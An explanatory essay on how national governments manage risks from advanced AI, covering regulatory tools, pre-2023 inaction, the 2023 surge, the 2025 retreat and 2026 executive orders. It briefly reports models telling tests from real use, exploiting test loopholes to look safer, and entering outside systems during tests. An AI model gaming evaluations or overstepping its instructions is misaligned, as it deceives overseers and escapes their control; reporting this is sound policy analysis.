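# The role of national governments in managing risks from advanced AI

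## What governments are asked to manage, and the tools they have

National governments, the companies that build advanced AI, their insurers and international organisations could all help manage its dangers. How much of this work governments should do, and with what powers, is one of the main disputes in AI policy. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, plus the stronger ones that people in the field expect to follow. Unlike software built for a single job, such as a chess program, a general-purpose system can draft a contract, write computer code, look for flaws in other people's code and answer questions about pathogens.

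Developers train such a system rather than writing it line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers run huge amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple connected units. Whenever the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. The finished model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that record those strengths. Nobody can yet work out from the weights everything a model will do, and models sometimes develop abilities that their makers did not predict. So a government that wants to check a model needs someone to run it in an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or is inclined to do.

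### Who builds it

A frontier company is one that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are few of them, partly because of the cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI probably had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six of the most notable Chinese companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Universities and state laboratories play little part. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which counts 59 models from the United States and 35 from China.

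The gap between the leading American and Chinese models is small and keeps changing. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's, led the top Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). By July the Chinese developer Moonshot had released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that such models lagged by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a company cannot comply with a government order to withdraw an open-weight model.

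Lawmakers also have to decide which models count as frontier AI. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed figure. Lawmakers could instead use a compute threshold, a rule that applies once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. A threshold is easy to check because outsiders can still estimate training computation, even though the leading companies, as Stanford HAI notes, have stopped disclosing parameter counts and dataset sizes for several of their largest systems. But Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation while the model is answering, so a threshold may become a less reliable guide to which models are dangerous. A capability standard measures the danger more directly,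 but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

### Three kinds of risk

People can misuse these systems, most clearly for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such an agent could also help a company defend its own network, and it is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

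Systems can also act against the intentions of the people who operate them. Bengio and colleagues class this under "malfunctions", together with more ordinary failures such as invented facts and faulty code. They report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, which can make them look safer than they are. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a true loss of control, in which no one has a clear path to regaining it. Later that year, models from several companies entered real outside systems during tests, so the narrower problem of systems overstepping their instructions is hard to dismiss as theoretical.

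The remaining kind of risk is harm to society at large, which can occur without criminal use or malfunction. If thousands of firms use AI to write their marketing copy, young writers may be unable to find work, even though no firm has done anything wrong. Bengio and colleagues reported signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, including writing, but no effect on overall employment at that point. They call risks of this kind "systemic risks". The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase to mean roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

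*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, conducted in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers between rounds after seeing one another's reasons. For 18 of the 24 risks, they gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. These estimates are high partly because the definition of catastrophe included not only more than a million deaths but also a financial loss above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

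The panel named AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, but gave the most responsibility for acting to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The most vulnerable groups therefore depend mostly on others to reduce the risk.

### The tools, from lightest to heaviest

Governments have roughly ten tools for dealing with a frontier company.

| Tool | What it obliges the company to do |
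|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Nothing in law; it makes a public promise and risks embarrassment if it breaks it. |
| Transparency requirement | Publish certain information about a model or about its safety practice. |
| Reporting requirement | Give a government body certain information, such as an account of a serious incident, usually in confidence. |
| Evaluation | Let testers examine what a model can do or is inclined to do, before or after release. |
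| Audit | Open its systems, records and practices to a reviewer who checks them against a standard. |
| Liability | Pay for harm that its models cause, under conditions that the law lays down. |
| Licensing | Obtain a permit before it trains or releases a model, and meet the conditions of the permit. |
| Emergency order | Stop, restrict or withdraw a particular model at once because officials see an acute danger. |
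| Ban | Refrain altogether from building a kind of system or from putting it to a given use. |
| State ownership | Give up control, so that officials decide what it builds and releases. |

These tools are ordered roughly by how much freedom the company loses, though a ruinous court judgment could easily hurt a company more than having to get a permit. Governments can also combine the tools. For example, a licence might require an audit, and the auditor might rely on evaluations.

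Voluntary commitments are the most developed of the ten. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. A typical framework consists of if-then commitments, under which the company takes a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI's version, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, requires safeguards and security controls for a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. At the "Critical" level, the company halts further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. These promises have had some effect, although each company sets its own capability levels, runs the tests and judges the results. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons,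 and released them with extra safeguards.

Transparency and reporting requirements turn part of this into law. Transparency requirements give information to the public, while reporting requirements give it to officials. California's Senate Bill 53 contains rules on both safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU AI Act and a South Korean framework law also impose duties. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge the effect of any of these laws. Voluntary and binding measures are less distinct than the table suggests, because a company can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice as a way of meeting its legal duties under the Act.

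Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, people attack the model and look for ways around its safeguards. An uplift study measures how much a model helps with a task by comparing a group that has access to it with a group that has only, for example, the internet. None of these can prove a model safe, because testers may miss a problem. An audit is broader, because the reviewer can also check whether the company follows its own procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers outside review of safety and security practices at the leading companies, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) covers what the reviewers would need. The second paper cites a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

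Two government bodies do much of the public testing. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests leading systems before and after release. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a reform that NIST (2025) announced. NIST's official account of its duties uses its latest name as the title, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows the US government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which Terrill (2026) discusses in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super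 intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

CAISI tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compares this with car safety. American officials crash-test cars, publish the data and set national safety standards, but CAISI has no such power over AI models. It also has duties that a crash-test laboratory lacks, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

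The heavier tools have precedents in other industries. Drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine, aviation authorities ground aircraft after a crash, and governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves. Many states still lack the lighter tools for AI. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public documents show what a government has set up but not how well it works, so practice may well be worse.

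### Four views, and what divides them

People who accept everything so far still want very different things from governments. Many want governments to pass binding laws and enforce them on every frontier company. Others would rely on companies, markets and existing law, with private auditors, insurers and courts providing most of the oversight. A third group wants governments to halt frontier development, at least until someone can show how to keep the resulting systems under control. Some think the state should develop the most advanced AI itself.

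Part of the disagreement is about what the technology will become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three predictions: that the first actor to build superintelligence will dominate all others, that humanity will lose control of it, or that AI will replace a great deal of human work without overturning the world order. Someone who believes the first has an obvious reason to want the state in charge of development, while someone who believes the second would naturally want to halt it. The third leaves more room for ordinary regulation, or for little regulation. These predictions don't fully determine which policies people support, though, and the paper notes that many experts hedge between them.

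The rest of the disagreement depends on four questions about how companies and governments actually behave. The first is whether companies keep their safety promises under competition. If a company keeps its commitments even when a rival is about to overtake it, the case for relying on companies looks much stronger, and binding rules might add little beyond administrative work.

A government that wants its own companies to beat another country's has some of the same reasons to cut corners as the companies do. CAISI's mixed duties suggest that this is a real possibility, though people who argue for state control usually assume that governments are outside the competition.

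Every tool beyond a voluntary promise depends to some degree on whether governments can know enough and act in time. Licensing and emergency orders depend on this most, because they require an official to judge a model before any harm occurs.

A government that can shut down or own a frontier AI company might use advanced AI against its own citizens or political opponents. This concern applies most to proposals for state development, but a licensing office could also favour friends and punish critics. Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe of its 24 risks.

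## Why states engaged slowly before 2023

Governments were writing about AI well before the public started using chatbots. In the last months of the Obama presidency, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which followed five public workshops and drew on 161 written submissions. Much of the report concerns self-driving cars, drones, jobs and research funding. The council used "general AI" to mean a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, and agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that such a system was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

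The council reasoned that government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not those concerns were justified. Officials could prepare for remote dangers by working on present ones, such as security and privacy, and by funding some long-term research. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a companion plan from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, has one paragraph on long-term safety. It calls for work on systems that might rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during testing. The White House's follow-up report that December dealt with automation and jobs.

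The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system is roughly one that pursues something other than what people want. Two of the strategy's ten governance actions followed from this concern. Officials would coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety across departments, and they would work with defence and security bodies and researchers to prevent catastrophic risks. Neither action placed any duty on companies. The strategy also promised a "pro-innovation" White Paper on regulation for early 2022, but the government did not publish it until March 2023.

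The European Commission proposed binding law in April 2021, but its draft AI Act had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, as Madiega (2023) noted in *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission sorted systems by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and a spam filter would not. A model that can do both jobs has no obvious place in this scheme. In November 2021, Slovenia proposed an exemption while it held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), selling or using a general-purpose system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

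In the United States, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on advancing AI for defence, and the commission published its final report in March 2021. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The trade publication Inside Defense observed that the commissioners framed most of their findings in terms of competition with China. They were mainly concerned about a rival's AI, although Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, also drew attention to the risk that military AI would escalate a conflict.

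China's regulators moved much faster than the EU's. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and had them in force by March 2022. Companies had to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and services able to sway public opinion had to file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Rules on synthetic media, including deepfakes, took effect in January 2023, about a year after the first draft. The EU's AI Act took more than three years. China's example shows that a state can regulate AI within months when officials recognise a harm they care about. It is hardly a model for democracies, because Chinese regulators don't have to negotiate with an elected parliament and much of what they wanted was control over public opinion. Neither set of Chinese rules dealt with loss of control or AI-assisted weapons.

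### Slow about catastrophe, not about AI

States were paying attention to AI years before 2023. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces a series of statements from the Group of Seven large democracies, starting in 2016. Ministers and leaders mostly praised AI's benefits, but they also mentioned bias, privacy, security and misuse. In 2020 the same countries helped found the Global Partnership on AI.

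Catastrophic risk got much less attention. Barack Obama discussed the possibility that AI threatens human survival in a 2016 interview, quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Chace therefore wasn't quite right to write, after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, that no country's leader had raised this possibility before the summit. Obama saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks of general intelligence, and expected a later generation to see it coming and work out what to do.

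A good explanation therefore has to explain why governments already working on AI did so little about its worst dangers. It also has to fit the sudden rise in attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A factor that was the same in 2021 and 2023 can't explain that rise by itself.

### Did the law simply lag?

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which lawyers call the pacing problem. The EU is the best example. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023) gives a simple account in which the Act's 2021 draft might have seemed appropriate for the technology of its day, but the Commission had not anticipated ChatGPT.

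Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, are less forgiving of the European Commission. The Commission set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular intended purpose, that June, ten months before the draft AI Act, but the Commission kept to its approach. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that an early decision shapes later ones because of the order of events.

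Path dependence explains some of the slowness, but much of the record doesn't fit the pacing problem. The Council's drafters exempted general-purpose systems by name in November 2021, so they had clearly noticed them. In May 2022, before ChatGPT, France proposed requirements for these systems during its Council presidency, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. American and British officials had chosen not to write a law on frontier models.

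Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. Yet they reached a political deal on general-purpose models in December 2023, just over a year after ChatGPT's release. The pacing problem explains why the EU's first draft fitted the technology badly, but not why so few governments wanted rules in the first place.

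### What scientists told officials

Disagreement among scientists explains more, at least for 2016, when an official who followed the majority view would have sided with the sceptics about superintelligence. MIRI's selection of the submissions to the White House includes one by Stephen Smith on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society. He wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery told officials that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, however, suggested public funding for research on aligning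 AI with its users' values, so that researchers would not be reacting to serious problems after the fact.

The council still relied on the consensus more than its evidence justified. In its covering letter, it called human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. That is hard to reconcile with a survey it cited later in the report, in which half of the AI researchers put the chance at 50% or more by 2040. The sceptics did not advise government to ignore safety. Smith called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and asked officials to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

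Scientific disagreement made it easy for governments to do little in 2016, but they didn't need scientists to agree before they acted. Ministers had already taken up the issue by the time a later UK Government paper on scenarios for 2030 described an intensifying debate over whether or when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

### What officials could see

Catastrophic AI had harmed no one, which seems to be a major reason states engaged slowly. Boine and Rolnick trace the effect of this lack of harm through the EU's changing definition of AI. In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that act with some autonomy to achieve goals, but its 2021 definition covered software built with certain techniques, including ordinary statistical methods.

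By then, two scandals had shaped what people meant by AI. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. In 2018 the public learned how Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters. Neither COMPAS's maker nor Cambridge Analytica called its product AI, but journalists and policymakers often did. European lawmakers then wrote rules suited to algorithms that misjudge or manipulate people, because those had caused trouble. China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes fit the same pattern.

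ChatGPT complicates this explanation because its release in November 2022 showed people what the technology could do without anything terrible happening. Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and any minister could try the system. The explanation works better if "visible harm" includes a visible ability that makes harm easier to imagine.

The concentration of expertise inside companies is a less convincing explanation. In 2016 academics and commercial laboratories still published most basic research, although the council warned that competition might make companies more secretive. The American government could also get advice from company experts. NSCAI's 15 members included people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but the commission concentrated on competition with China. Kraus recounts that when British ministers decided in 2023 that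 they wanted technical staff, they announced £100 million for a new taskforce. Hiring remains difficult, but the shortage of expertise before 2023 seems to have been at least as much a result of the low priority governments gave to AI risks as a cause of it.

DeepMind and OpenAI had said for years that they wanted to build general intelligence, but perhaps officials didn't believe them. The council mentioned the fears of "some influential industry leaders" alongside science fiction stories. Such skepticism was fairly reasonable in 2016, when the most impressive AI system played the board game Go. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, offered the less charitable theory that officials knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public.

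Disbelief has also outlasted most of the other conditions. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites an AI policy adviser who described Congress in June 2025 as generally disbelieving companies that said they were working on superintelligence. This is one adviser's impression, passed on by campaigners who want governments to do far more. Still, it would help explain why legislators could become very interested in AI after 2022 without becoming equally worried about losing control of it.

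### Elections and industry

On this record, short electoral terms are a weak explanation for the slow response, though a popular one. A minister who expects to leave office in four years has little reason to spend money on a danger twenty years away. But China's leaders face no competitive elections, and their binding rules before 2023 did no more about catastrophic risk than Western ones did. Terms of office also did not get longer in November 2022, but people began to think the danger might arrive sooner. If a minister thinks a disaster could happen before the next election, a short term may even be a reason to hurry.

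The wish to attract industry clearly influenced what governments were willing to do. According to Digital Watch's *UK adopts AI strategy*, British ministers wanted the 2021 strategy to bring in international investment. They also promised rules "without creating unnecessary burdens". But this motive seems to have become stronger after 2022, just as governments were paying more attention. Kraus notes that France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy about 18 months later in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that compliance costs could kill it. The wish to attract industry explains why governments preferred light rules and why some later retreated, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they weren't thinking about catastrophe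 in 2016.

### Poor intuition for exponential trends

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles at regular intervals. People often underestimate this kind of growth because the early part of the curve looks almost flat.

Early COVID-19 is the usual example of the danger of waiting for visible harm. If infections double every three days, roughly the rate in several European countries in March 2020, a hundred infections become about 100,000 in a month. Deaths come about three weeks after infection, which is enough time for seven doublings, so when the first patients die there are 128 times as many infections as when they caught the virus. An official who judges the epidemic by its visible harm therefore greatly underestimates its size. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told British MPs in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have cut the death toll by at least half.

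Poor intuition may not have caused this delay, though. British officials had advisers whose models projected the growth in infections. Taiwan and South Korea, which had been through earlier coronavirus outbreaks, reacted sooner, so experience may have mattered more than intuition about numbers.

The International Energy Agency's solar projections are a stranger case because specialists with good data made them. For years, the agency's main scenarios showed annual solar installations staying fairly close to their level at the time of publication. Actual installations rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to over 100 in 2020. The agency says its scenarios describe where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. If so, the projections were too low because the agency kept renewing a cautious assumption, not because it was unable to foresee accelerating growth.

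The 2016 White House report looks more like the solar case. The council knew that progress was fast, and reported that the best error rate in an image-recognition contest had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. But it rejected extrapolating from success on one task to much broader abilities, which it called "tempting but incorrect" in a footnote. Nobody at the time had a good measure of generality to extrapolate. The lack of one became a weaker excuse in 2018, when OpenAI published figures showing that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months. Officials may not have grasped what that implied, but nothing in the policy documents shows this, and they would have been just as inactive if they had understood the implications and not believed them.

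### Was it reasonable to wait?

If officials relied mostly on what they had seen and what most scientists told them, they were not clearly wrong to do so. AI forecasts had a poor record. The council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI no more than 20 years away. In another review, technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin tosses. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

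A licensing law passed in 2016 might well have covered the wrong machines. One milestone researchers suggested to the White House was a robot that could do the full range of housecleaning as well as a person. Acting early can also make later law worse. EU lawmakers had to attach rules for general-purpose models to an Act designed around intended uses, which Boine and Rolnick compare to fitting a square peg into a round hole. British ministers argued in 2021 that existing regulators could respond to particular harms much faster than government could agree on rules covering every sector.

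This defence works well for 2016, but less well for each year after. The council had recommended that officials watch for milestones and report them to senior leaders. Another suggested milestone was transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The council's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. By June 2020, GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions. Whether it met the milestone is debatable, but it came close enough that someone should have been explaining it to ministers.

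In September 2021 the British government was still promising "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI". Obama had imagined in an interview that people would have three to five decades to see general AI coming, but GPT-3 appeared less than four years later. A few technically trained officials could have followed progress in AI at little cost and without committing anyone to a law.

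## How government attention rose, fell and returned after 2022

Within four months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, 58% of American adults had heard of it, according to Pew polling that Kraus cites. Governments' interest in catastrophic risk rose quickly over the next year, faded in 2025 and returned in 2026. The models kept improving throughout, so their capabilities alone do not explain these changes in interest.

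### Alarm in 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for six months. Thousands of people signed the letter, which also called for governments to intervene, but no company paused. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who signed, said in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that a pause had never been realistic. He still considered the letter a success because it put AI risk on the public agenda.

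In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was easy to sign because it proposed no particular policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Their signatures made it hard for officials to treat extinction as a concern held only by people outside the industry.

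The effect of the letters is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT. Similar warnings had reached the White House in 2016 and changed very little, which suggests that officials needed to see the technology first. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, also thought the timing suggested that the new language models had drawn the attention, rather than any special push by campaigners. Ulrik Horn, replying to Barnett, gave more credit to research groups whose earlier work had made the arguments respectable. Probably ChatGPT got ministers interested, and the letters and older research then gave them something specific to worry about.

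In the following months, the G7 countries drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers, which covered tests for models that copy themselves. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed the strongest American measure of the period. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to demand regular reports from any company training a "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines these as large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. In 2016 the White House had set aside concerns about AI evading human control.

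Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, but they didn't have to pass the tests. Until officials chose a better criterion, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. The threshold was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. It was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

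Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in just under 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, but officials would still have known who owned machines that could reach it within weeks.

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China and the United States both signed the closing declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States launched their safety institutes that month, and Japan, Canada and South Korea later announced their own. The British institute's stated aims included testing for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators.

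Barnett published his post on the day the summit opened. He criticised what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. He expected regulation to become stricter and broader as models became more powerful and the public grew more afraid of losing control of them. He thought that AI would improve noticeably over years, that experts would give officials decent advice, and that people naturally care about not being killed. At the end of 2023, his prediction looked fairly safe.

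### Retreat in 2025

Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, illustrates the change with the summits' names. Bletchley had hosted an "AI Safety Summit", but the meeting in Paris in February 2025 was an "AI Action Summit". US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Participants announced more than $100 billion of investment.

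President Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule the previous September, but never finished it. Britain then renamed its institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, and the United States renamed its own institute a few months later. In June the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that, as Kraus notes, does not contain the word "safety". The White House published an AI Action Plan in July that included a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation", though the plan also addressed some risks.

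Governments probably retreated less than these events suggest. AISI kept testing frontier models under its new name, and several of the safety institutes kept working together. The main change was that governments became less willing to talk about danger in public and to promise new rules.

Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers three explanations for waning interest: governments change, other priorities become more urgent, and officials grow more worried about competitiveness. She doesn't rank them, but the record allows a rough ranking.

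The change of government in Washington clearly mattered. Some Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, associated AI safety with left-wing social policy. They had some basis for this, since Biden had put rules on biological weapons in the same executive order as commitments on racial equity and collective bargaining. Anyone who disliked those commitments had a reason to want the whole order repealed.

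But France started planning its Action Summit well before Trump's election, under a president who had been in office since 2017. In Britain, the change of government should have led to more regulation, because the Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. Labour then kept postponing the bill to introduce them.

Fear of falling behind fits more of the cases. It had already turned France against binding rules in late 2023, and it got much stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, suffered record losses on the stock market, and one influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Paris summit opened two weeks after the Nvidia crash. R1 surprised people with its capability, much as ChatGPT had, but it pushed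 governments in nearly the opposite direction. A new ability seems to make politicians care more about AI, and whether they then worry about safety or about falling behind depends a lot on who built the system.

There is less evidence about competing priorities, which may have mattered in ways that leave few traces in public documents.

The decline in government attention doesn't seem to have started with voters. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed almost level while their government lost interest, and was 50% in mid-2025. Because the question is about daily life, it doesn't measure how many people worried about catastrophe.

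Whittlestone advised people working on safety to prepare policies for the next rise in interest. She thought "a stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure" might cause it, and governments faced both in 2026.

### Mythos and the June 2026 order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their own software first. It also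 discussed the model's abilities with American officials, and AISI ran its own tests.

The maintainers of OpenBSD and the video software patched the flaws, so those examples were real, though a sceptic might discount some of Anthropic's account because the company benefits when people think its models are powerful. Withholding the model gave governments only a short time to prepare. Just Security, an American law and policy site, expected other developers to reach similar capabilities, including Chinese companies that had repeatedly matched American models within months. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

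According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted a change in White House policy. This is plausible because the danger was specific. Officials didn't have to accept any theory about superintelligence to see that a model like Mythos could break into government computers.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but called off the signing at short notice. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Trump said that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June, in which the lobbying firm BGR found only two notable changes (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and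 Security Executive Order*, 2026). The more important one gave the government up to 30 days of access to a model instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials and the developer jointly choose which partners get early access, so that hospitals or banks, for example, can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Other sections cover the defence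 of government networks, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and the prosecution of people who use AI to commit computer crimes.

Trump's order sets deadlines only for officials and creates no duty for developers. One clause rules out using the section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or permit. Biden's order was broader. It imposed a legal duty to report, and its definition included biological weapons and loss of control. Trump's order covers only cyber capabilities, but it gives officials a way to examine a model before other organisations receive it.

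The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), still called the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. That is fair by the standard of Trump's earlier orders, which mostly dealt with deregulation and state laws. But the public ended up with less information than before. Within about a week, officials told CAISI, which had published more than 40 evaluations, to stop publishing them while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

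### The summer incidents

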